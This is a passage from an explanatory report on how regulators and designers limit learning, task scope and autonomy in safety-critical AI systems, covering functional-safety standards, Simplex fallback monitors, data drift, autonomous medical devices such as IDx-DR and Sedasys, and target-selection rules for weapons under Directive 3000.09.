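| Role of the AI | When it may learn |
|---|---|
| Works inside the safety system | During development only |
| Helps engineers develop the safety system | During development only |
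| Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | During development only |
| Cannot affect the safety function, because of separation and control | During development or in operation |

An AI that schedules a factory's production could therefore keep learning if nothing it did could disable or overload the emergency stop. An AI that triggers the emergency stop would have to be frozen, and its designers would need suitable methods for demonstrating its safety. The scheme has no approved use in the first three roles for AI so opaque that nobody knows of such methods.

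This is more permissive than the common reading of IEC 61508, because it allows a trained model in a safety system under some conditions. But it still limits learning almost everywhere that learning could affect safety. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted also notes that the old entry on AI fault correction is under review for future editions.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as covering both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect against AI. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Railway engineers are more cautious. *Railway Applications*, a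 draft amendment to their software standard, would acknowledge the potential of AI in areas not critical to safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also requires models to stop learning before approval. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, applies to models that learn offline and excludes systems that keep learning in operation.

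Aviation has an extra reason for this cap. An authority approves a type of aircraft, and each aircraft of that type has to match the approved design. If 200 airliners learned from their own flights, the operator would soon have 200 different versions of the software. An investigator who found a fault in one would not know whether the others had it. Freezing the model keeps the software identical across the fleet, and the developer can still train a better version on the ground and submit it for approval.

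### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Freezing a complex model stops it from changing but does not make it easier to verify. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, addressed this problem in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) with Simplex, a design that pairs two controllers. The complex controller normally runs the system but may contain undiscovered errors. The simple one performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor switches control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it.

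Sha argues for simplicity because development effort is limited. In his model, a program's failure rate is proportional to its complexity divided by the effort spent on developing and checking it, so a program ten times as complex needs ten times the effort to be equally reliable. A common alternative is to build three full versions and take the majority output, but each version then gets a third of the effort, which triples its failure rate in the model. Sha would instead concentrate the checking on a small program that can keep the system safe.

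The states from which the simple controller can recover form the recovery region. For many control systems, engineers can define it with an inequality:

xᵀPx ≤ 1

Here x is a list of measurements, such as tilt and speed, expressed as deviations from a safe resting state. Engineers calculate P, a table of numbers, so that the left-hand side keeps falling while the simple controller is in control and no state inside the region breaks a physical limit. A system that starts inside the region therefore stays inside and settles toward the resting state.

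A warehouse vehicle driving towards a wall gives an easier example. Suppose the simple controller can only brake, at b = 2 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so the vehicle can recover as long as

v²/(2b) ≤ d

where d is the distance to the wall. The monitor checks every tenth of a second. Since it cannot intervene between checks, it calculates where the vehicle would be at the next one if the complex controller accelerated as hard as the motor allows, which is 1 m/s² in this case. If the inequality would no longer hold, it switches immediately.

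At the first check, the vehicle is moving at 4 m/s and is 5 m from the wall. A tenth of a second of full acceleration would bring it to 4.1 m/s with 4.60 m left. It would then need 4.20 m to stop, so the complex controller stays in charge.

The complex controller now misclassifies the wall as open floor and accelerates. At the second check, the vehicle is moving at 4.1 m/s and is 4.60 m from the wall. Another tenth of a second could bring it to 4.2 m/s at 4.18 m from the wall, when it would need 4.41 m to stop. The monitor therefore switches controllers, and the vehicle brakes and stops about 40 cm from the wall. If the monitor had switched one check later, the vehicle would have hit the wall at almost 1 m/s.

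The monitor needed only the speed, the distance and a correct figure for braking performance, so it could work without detecting that the complex controller had misread the scene. Simplex can therefore make a system safe even when nobody fully understands its main controller. It limits what the complex controller may do near the boundary, but elsewhere that controller can be as sophisticated as its designers want.

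Braking is a good fallback for a warehouse vehicle, but an aircraft in flight needs a simple controller that can keep it flying. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated controller designed for it and a second based on the older, better understood control laws of the 747.

The ISO and IEC report recommends similar arrangements for AI, with either a conventional backup controller or a safe default such as switching off the power. It also warns that simple limits can restrict a learned controller so much that it merely imitates the limiter. In the warehouse, engineers might allow for a slippery floor by assuming braking of only 1 m/s². With the vehicle travelling at 4 m/s, the monitor would then have to intervene almost 9 m from the wall, and the vehicle would spend much more of its time braking.

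A verified backup does not make it safe to let the complex controller learn without limit, either. Suppose the backup fails once in every 1,000 uses. If the complex controller needs the backup once a year, an accident should happen about once in 1,000 years. If learning makes the controller worse, so that it needs the backup ten times a year, an accident should happen about once in 100 years. An example of indirect influence in the report is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the report's scheme allows such an AI to learn only during development.

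### When conditions change

A frozen system can become less safe when its surroundings change. Engineers call it data drift when the inputs stop resembling the training data, perhaps because a hospital buys a new scanner, and concept drift when the right answer for a given input changes. The ISO and IEC report gives the example of a model that judges how close a worker may safely stand to a machine. If the factory speeds up the machine, a distance that used to be safe becomes unsafe.

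Drift is common. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four types of model on 32 datasets from fields including healthcare, transport and finance. Performance degraded over time in 91% of the model-dataset combinations. This makes stable performance a poor default assumption, though it does not mean that 91% of deployed models become dangerous, since many of the datasets had nothing to do with safety.

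Drift can also be hard to notice. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) followed models in US veterans' hospitals over nine years. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but they increasingly overstated the risk. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this, while its doctors received more and more unnecessary warnings.

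Change can also be abrupt. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The covid-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the model was producing false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues describe the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

Simple controllers have the same weakness. If the warehouse vehicle's brakes wear until they deliver only 1.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 5.6 m to stop from 4.1 m/s. The monitor would still switch at 4.60 m, following a rule that engineers verified for unworn brakes, and the vehicle would hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s.

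Defenders of locking reply that the maker can still update a locked algorithm by watching for drift, retraining the model offline, testing the result and releasing it as a new version. This keeps the benefit of learning, and each version is tested before release. Change control plans are meant to speed up this process. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also discusses plans for detecting data drift after release.

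Learning in operation can also make drift worse. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert and colleagues describe how a useful model can corrupt its own future training data. If a sepsis model works, doctors treat the patients it flags, and many of them never develop sepsis. A model that learns from those records may then treat the warning signs as harmless. People can correct for this when they retrain a model offline, but a system that updates itself overnight may absorb the error before anyone checks.

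The reply is convincing for gradual drift if somebody monitors the device and releases new versions. There is reason to doubt that this will happen, because few makers use change plans, and a maker without one may need to file a full new application to correct a drifting model. Monitoring also depends on finding out soon enough whether the device was right. A hospital learns within days whether a patient's kidneys failed, but it may take years to discover that a screening program missed a cancer.

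Retraining and testing are unlikely to be fast enough for sudden changes, so a fallback matters more. Michigan could switch off its sepsis model because doctors and nurses could still watch for sepsis themselves. The case for letting a system adapt by itself is stronger when there is no such fallback.

Designers can sometimes allow a little adaptation without giving up the test. The ISO and IEC report describes models that estimate correction factors from their inputs, for use where retraining is impractical. The warehouse vehicle could measure its braking each time it stopped and update b, while the rest of the software stayed frozen. Engineers could test the monitor across the range of values they allowed, say from 1 to 2 m/s², and have the vehicle stop for repairs if its braking fell below the lower limit.

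## Limits on task and independence in medical machines

A locked algorithm can still do many jobs or act unsupervised. Regulators therefore also limit a medical machine's generality, by restricting which tasks it performs, and its autonomy, by restricting what it may decide without a clinician.

A medical machine can have a tight limit on its independence and almost none on its task, or the reverse. Surgeons use the da Vinci robot for many kinds of operation, but they control its every movement. Software that looks for a single eye disease can give its result without a doctor checking it.

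### An eye test that needs no doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it may lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. The trial tested IDx-DR, software that detects the disease in primary care clinics. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*).

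Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software gives one of two results. ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) quotes them as "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result, and the clinic must retest or refer the patient.

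Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision, which permits the software only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with images from one camera, the Topcon NW400. Clinics may not use it to screen for diabetes itself or for eye diseases other than retinopathy, such as glaucoma.

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, more detailed images, which expert readers graded without seeing the software's result. The researchers could compare the two for 819 people:

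| Software's result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |

The software found 87% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 90% of those without it. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the confidence interval for the first extends down to about 82%. It found all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy and missed one of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight.

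The researchers deliberately recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes, so 24% of the group had the disease the test detects. In a clinic where only 10% had it, the same accuracy would mean that about half of the people referred would not have the disease, compared with 27% in the trial. About 98% of the negative results would be right.

The FDA could accept false alarms because they lead to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. It could accept missed cases because the disease progresses slowly, so there is usually another chance to catch it at the next screening. The narrow task also made the software testable, because experts can establish the right answer to one yes-or-no question for hundreds of people. But a narrow task would not be enough if a single mistake could kill the patient.

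The software limits what the device can diagnose, while the limit on patients is only a rule on the label. The software looks for signs of retinopathy, so it cannot diagnose glaucoma. It would presumably still give a result if a clinic photographed someone with an earlier diagnosis, whom the label excludes. The limit on patients is clearly a deliberate cap, but the missing glaucoma test may be partly a shortfall. Abràmoff and colleagues say there was much less evidence that detecting glaucoma early was worthwhile, so the maker had less reason to build a test for it.

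Because its task is narrow, the software can miss other eye diseases. It did not flag six people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the researchers estimated that about two of them had the disease. It also cleared 13 people with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. An eye doctor might have noticed these problems, so a negative result does not replace an ordinary eye examination. The software is still an improvement for someone who would otherwise have had no examination.

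New evidence can loosen the limits. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that the 2022 version of the software kept the same task and patient group. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial that the maker funded in 2023 of another version for a cheaper handheld camera. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a rival system, AEYE-DS, on the same narrow question in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

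### A sedation machine with an anaesthetist on call

Sedasys also had a narrow task, but its mistakes could stop a patient's breathing within minutes. The machine, from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon, gave the anaesthetic propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper gut. In the United States, the drug's label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia, but Sedasys was meant to let doctors and nurses without that training give the drug.

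According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and checked whether patients could still squeeze a handset when prompted. The initial maintenance dose could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or 5.25 mg a minute for someone weighing 70 kg. Staff had to wait three minutes between increases in the rate and 90 seconds between extra doses.

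The machine could reduce or stop the drug by itself if the patient's oxygen fell, but only staff could raise the dose. Early automated insulin pumps were similarly limited, since they could only withhold insulin. However, staff could order an extra dose of the drug even while an alarm warned that the patient had stopped breathing, and the machine would give a warning but not block the dose.

In a trial of 1,000 patients, half had Sedasys and half had the usual sedatives, a benzodiazepine and an opioid. Oxygen fell too low in 5% of colonoscopy patients on Sedasys and 15% of those on the usual drugs. Patients recovered in under three minutes on average with Sedasys and about six with the usual drugs. Because Sedasys gave propofol and the other group received different drugs, the trial cannot separate the machine's effect from propofol's.

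The FDA's main worry also came from the trial, in which twelve Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five (1.0%) in the other group. With so few cases the difference could be chance, but the new users had no training to manage deep sedation.

The restrictions came from several places:

| Restriction | Origin |
|---|---|
| Colonoscopy and upper-gut examinations only | Already the proposed use when the FDA granted a fast review in April 2008 |
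| Minimal to moderate sedation | The machine's intended purpose, which the FDA's approval made binding |
| Adults who are healthy or have only mild illness | FDA and Ethicon, in place of the age limit of 70 that an advisory panel wanted |
| One team member who does nothing but manage sedation | The panel, by 10 votes to 0 |
| Special training for users | The panel, by 9 votes to 1, with the FDA later demanding a stronger programme |
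| An anaesthesia professional on site | The FDA, after the panel had voted |

Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) says that the American Society of Anesthesiologists campaigned against the machine and relented once its use was limited to routine procedures. But the FDA was already reviewing the machine for those procedures five years before approving it, so the limit was probably less of a concession than it sounds.

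The panel voted 8 to 2 in 2009 to back the device, subject to conditions. But AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports that the FDA rejected it the following year and that Ethicon appealed. The anaesthesiologists' society supported the rejection, according to Becker's ASC's *J&J’s Ethicon Endo-Surgery Receives Canadian, European Approval for Computer-Assisted Sedation System*. The FDA approved the machine in May 2013 with the on-site requirement, which it expected Ethicon to include in its contract with every facility.

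The FDA set out two studies through which Ethicon could get that requirement lifted. In one, of 866 patients, staff had to respond to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure would keep the requirement in place. In the other, of 7,430 patients, the requirement would stay after two rescues by an anaesthesia professional, or after one if poor training had caused it.

The conditions were clear, but meeting them required more than 8,000 patients. According to Gizmodo, only four hospitals were using the machine by mid-2015, so each would have had to supply about 2,000. The restriction probably held back sales, which made it harder to gather the evidence that could get it lifted.

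### Why Sedasys failed

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in March 2016. Gapinski quotes the company in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* as wanting to focus on products with higher growth. The company was also restructuring its device business and planned to cut about 3,000 jobs.

Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the limits of Sedasys. They say the machine could lower the dose but not raise it, its dosing was too slow for busy clinics, and moderate sedation did not satisfy patients or doctors. The last point fits poorly with the trial, in which doctors rated Sedasys at 92 out of 100 and the usual sedation at 76. But doctors accustomed to having an anaesthetist give propofol may have judged the machine differently, since they could already offer deeper sedation.

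Whether the machine saves money is harder to assess. Engadget puts the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 per procedure with the machine and $2,000 without it, while *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* lists high costs among the reasons for the withdrawal. Both may be right, because the on-site rule could cancel the saving. If an anaesthetist on standby costs as much as one who sedates patients directly, sharing one among four rooms adds $500 to each procedure, which still leaves a large saving. A clinic with one room would pay the full $2,000 plus the cost of the machine. A hospital that already has anaesthetists in the building would pay much less.

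The rule therefore hurt Sedasys most in small clinics, where replacing an anaesthetist would have been most useful. It is unlikely to fully explain why the business failed. Canada and Europe had approved the machine in 2010, but those markets did not sustain the business. Professional opposition may have discouraged hospitals, and ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* records a serious recall in 2015, after disinfectants not specified in the instructions had damaged the control unit's plastic. The restrictions look like a substantial cause, but nobody sold an unrestricted version for comparison.

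### How much surgical robots do alone

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched almost 38,000 FDA records from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots, which they sorted by how much each could do without the surgeon. The descriptions below of the two highest levels follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
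|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Plans a procedure for a particular patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs complete procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 |

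The three robots at level 3 have narrow jobs: milling bone for joint replacements, taking prostate biopsies and harvesting hair follicles. Most of the 49 systems can assist with a variety of procedures. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon must decide which automated actions the robot may carry out, which puts a human in the loop. Once the bone-milling robot starts cutting, the surgeon only supervises, a role known as being "on the loop".

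The levels are imprecise because they depend on how much of the operation is graded. *Surgery 4.0* grades the step in which the machine cuts tissue, so it puts robotic bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery. Grading the whole operation, including the surgeon's planning and approval, would give the same robot a lower level.

Researchers have given robots more independence in the laboratory. In July 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot, SRT-H, had performed a key part of a gallbladder removal by itself. Iversen (2025), in *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos*, says the robot learned from videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers. It then completed 17 tasks in sequence, including identifying ducts, placing clips and cutting tissue.

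*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that the team tested the robot on animal organs outside the body, although Musto describes the subject as a "lifelike patient" in *A robot might perform your next surgery*. These organs do not bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The experiment shows that a robot can handle soft tissue through a long sequence of steps, but it provides little evidence of how often the robot would injure a living person.

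SRT-H used da Vinci hardware, the same kind that moves only under a surgeon's control in hospitals. That dependence on the surgeon was mostly a shortfall in capability when no software could operate alone, but it becomes a deliberate cap as such software improves.

American rules do not ban autonomous surgery. The FDA authorises each device separately, and it had authorised more than 50 robotic systems by December 2026 (RAPS, *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*). In September it issued draft guidance on surgical robots (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups have asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements and clearer advice on animal tests and simulations (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). At a two-day FDA workshop that opened on 2 December, participants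 discussed how to weigh the benefits and risks of robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate remotely.

Lee and colleagues note speculation that the FDA would put robots at levels 4 and 5 in its highest risk class, which requires the most demanding form of approval, the one Sedasys had to go through. IDx-DR makes its diagnosis alone but is only in the moderate class, so the FDA evidently gives more weight to what a mistake would do to the patient than to independence itself.

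### Who pays for the limit

Limiting a device to a narrow task mainly reduces its maker's sales, because the maker must run another trial for each new camera or group of patients. The device still saves labour for the patients it covers. Requiring a clinician to take part can eliminate this saving, even though replacing scarce or expensive staff is often the reason for automating. A hospital with a level 3 robot still pays for a surgeon throughout the operation, so better results have to justify the robot's price.

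*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract for the device's results, and calls this arrangement exceptional. With surgical robots, the surgeon who approves each automated action remains responsible. A manufacturer that wants to remove the clinician may therefore have to take on the clinician's legal risk, which gives it a reason to keep the task narrow.

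The people who ask for a cap on a machine's capability do not always bear its cost. With Sedasys, hospitals paid for the standby staff, and Johnson & Johnson lost its investment. The anaesthesiologists who wanted the cap understood the dangers of propofol better than almost anyone, but they also stood to lose work to the machine. That interest does not make their safety concern wrong, and the FDA had its own evidence of patients becoming too deeply sedated.

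Some patients were probably worse off without Sedasys, too. If the trial's results held in ordinary use, colonoscopy patients given the older drugs instead had more episodes of low oxygen and took longer to recover. Nobody counts the harm caused by a hospital not having the machine, although the FDA would have heard about a death under Sedasys.

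## Limits on target selection in weapons

Armed forces limit the autonomy of weapons mainly by restricting how they select targets. Missiles have steered themselves for decades without much controversy, because a person normally picks the target before launch.

The best-known restriction of this kind is Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, which now uses the name Department of War. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

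### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets out the current categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it.
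- An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after activation without any further action by an operator.

Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop. These categories classify weapons by autonomy, not intelligence. A missile with sophisticated guidance is semi-autonomous if an officer chose its target, while a crude gun that fires at anything that moves is autonomous.

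The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) does not ban autonomous weapons. It lets some uses go through the normal approval process and requires senior officials to review the rest. The 2012 version exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this special review. It exempts supervised weapons only if they defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and they may not select people as targets. It exempts fully autonomous systems only if they use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The 2023 revision also exempts the defence of uncrewed vehicles.

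For any other use, the 2012 text requires two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve the weapon twice. Before formal development, they check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack in the intended time, and that there is a plan for realistic tests. Before the weapon enters service, they check the test results, training and controls, and lawyers complete a review. If engineers later change the software, they must retest it to show that the critical safety features still work. The deputy secretary can waive everything except the legal review when there is an urgent military need.

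The directive explicitly permits weapons with a human on the loop, and it gives officials a way to approve weapons with a human neither in nor on the loop. Its text therefore doesn't support what a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

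Every weapon the directive covers must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

There is a reasonable case for varying the limits on target selection by setting, because a rule strict enough for a drone over a city could leave a ship defenceless. A ship under attack from twenty missiles on the open sea may have seconds to respond and no civilians nearby, while the drone may have minutes to respond and thousands of civilians below.

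But the vagueness makes the limit very hard to check from outside, because no measurement of a weapon could show that its operators exercised too little judgment. The three categories are much easier to check, since one can at least ask who selected the target.

### How real weapons fit

Four systems illustrate the categories and where they become unclear. The descriptions come from Just Security, and several are based on reports from manufacturers or Ukrainian intelligence.

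| System | What it can do alone | What people do | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel, early 1990s) | Finds and destroys enemy radars | Launch it | Autonomous |
| Altius 600 and 700 (Anduril) | Recognises and tracks targets, coordinates with other drones | Approve or abort each attack | Semi-autonomous in use |
| Drones in Operation Spiderweb (Ukraine, June 2025) | Adjusted course and found targets after losing the radio link | Chose the final target groups on screen | Semi-autonomous |
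| V2U (Russia, February 2025) | Reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets | Launch it | Autonomous |

The Harpy is an autonomous weapon that works without modern AI. It responds only to radar signals, which are much easier to recognise than soldiers. This narrow task limits the ways it can go wrong, though it could still hit a radar beside a hospital.

The Altius drone is the clearest example of a deliberate cap. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone could complete an attack unless somebody intervened. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described a stricter arrangement, in which the operator makes the final decision on each target. The company's design and the users' procedures therefore prevent the drone from doing all that it could. According to Just Security, such policies often reflect remaining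 technical weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking.

In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the target groups, but the drones could use onboard cameras to identify and prioritise targets within them. The 2012 directive allows this kind of division. If a semi-autonomous drone loses contact, for example because of jamming, it may continue towards targets a person has already selected but may not choose new ones. The directive does not specify how much a drone may decide within the approved group.

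The V2U works where jamming makes radio control impossible. Keeping a human in the loop requires a working link to the weapon, so when an enemy can cut that link, a military must either lose the weapon or let it select targets itself. This gives militaries a reason to abandon a cap on autonomy. Hospitals and factories don't have that reason, since a doctor supervising a surgical robot, for example, has no opponent trying to cut the connection.

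A weapon's category may remain in dispute even after its manufacturer has described how it works. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputed this and said that a person is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

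### The formation that scatters

Just Security also describes a harder, hypothetical case. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and a commander approves an attack by a swarm of drones. When the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive counts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group, so the swarm was semi-autonomous at launch, but it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one once they have scattered.

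A tank moving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That area may contain other tanks, including damaged ones whose crews are surrendering, as well as tractors and buses that the commander never considered. If the drones arrived after five minutes, the area would be only about 20 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so the commander's approval quickly becomes less informative.

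If a drone then hits the wrong vehicle, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by adding numerical limits to each approval, such as a maximum search area and a time after which the drones must abort or request approval again. The 2012 text already requires weapons to complete an attack in the time their operators intend, but it sets no maximum time.

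### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, shows why militaries want people involved and why their involvement may not be enough. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies them. The crew must order each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the computer fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless the crew stops it.

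On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

A British board of inquiry found that the computer had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for recognising such missiles were broad, and the descending aircraft met them. The aircraft's electronic identification system had probably failed. The battery also lacked its normal communications equipment, so it could not receive wider information about friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched a missile.

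A human was in the loop in that accident, but the crew had little information besides the computer's mistaken classification, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Human approval adds little protection when the person approving sees only the machine's conclusion.

Commanders reacted to the Tornado's loss by keeping launchers on standby. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, has described how this precaution failed on 2 April. When a false missile track appeared, an officer prepared by ordering the launchers to "ready". The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate order to attack.

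In 2005, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board criticised crews for operating the Patriot largely automatically. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in the actual war Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If all those flights had passed within a Patriot's range and the computer had misclassified one in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets, or nearly one for every two real missiles.

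The task force called for more operator control, better identification of friendly aircraft, and changes to software, displays and training. Several requirements in the 2012 directive address the same failures. Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show what the system is doing, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive still allows supervised weapons to defend bases, because a crew that had to approve every shot could be too slow to stop a missile barrage.

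### A limit with numbers

The 2012 directive excludes mines, although a mine attacks whoever steps on it without consulting anyone. International law limits them separately. A protocol that countries agreed in 1996, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft, rockets or artillery scatter from a distance. It contains two numerical limits:

- At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days.
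- No more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

The second limit depends on a backup, such as a battery that runs out and leaves the mine unable to explode. If an army scatters 10,000 mines and 1,000 fail to destroy themselves, the backup may fail in at most 10 of those 1,000, so it must work at least 99% of the time.

The protocol limits how long a mine can select targets, but doesn't make that selection more accurate. The time limit matters because farmers may be working in six months where soldiers are today. An engineer can also verify the limit by testing a sample of mines and counting the failures, but no such test exists for "appropriate levels of judgment."

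Even precise limits need someone to check them, but the protocol has no inspectors and relies on countries to report on themselves. It also let governments postpone the limits for up to nine years, and China and Pakistan were among those that did. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, and both have reportedly scattered anti-personnel mines by rocket since 2022. Nobody can count how many of those mines remain live after 30 and 120 days on an active battlefield.

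More than 160 countries went further and joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. The 1996 limits still bind all five, so their withdrawal made the weaker numerical rule more important.

The same UN convention has hosted talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 the UN called for a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban fully autonomous weapons. A group of government experts worked on a draft text and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. As Just Security noted that summer, the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. Governments could set limits in days and percentages in a mine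 treaty because they agreed on what counted as a mine.

### Pressure on the directive in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause stops suppliers from adding their own restrictions but leaves the Pentagon's internal rules in place.

Those rules came under review in June, when President Trump directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what changes the department was considering. Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill and so easier to go to war.

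Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the directive's previous update at the Pentagon, was less worried. He expected the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the directive required. This is plausible for a weapon that might hit its own side, as the Patriot did, but less reassuring about mistakes that harm only foreign civilians, because those do not threaten the soldiers who use the weapon.

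In any rewrite of the Pentagon's policy, the list of exempt uses and the definition of a specific target group deserve the closest reading. If the Pentagon decided that "any armoured vehicle in this valley" was a specific target group, many weapons that now need senior review would be classed as semi-autonomous without any change to their software.

The directive also covers only part of how militaries now use AI. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, not much longer than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado, although many officers can review targets at the same time. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military site. The reports do not establish that AI caused the error. But a person who approves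 targets from a machine's list can satisfy the directive and still have little chance to notice a mistake in it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also bar AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon, and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. These limits would be harder to remove than those in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because only Congress could repeal them. However, the bill repeats the directive's phrase about human judgment without defining it, so it would strengthen enforcement of a limit that remains vague. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was still weighing additions to the bill.

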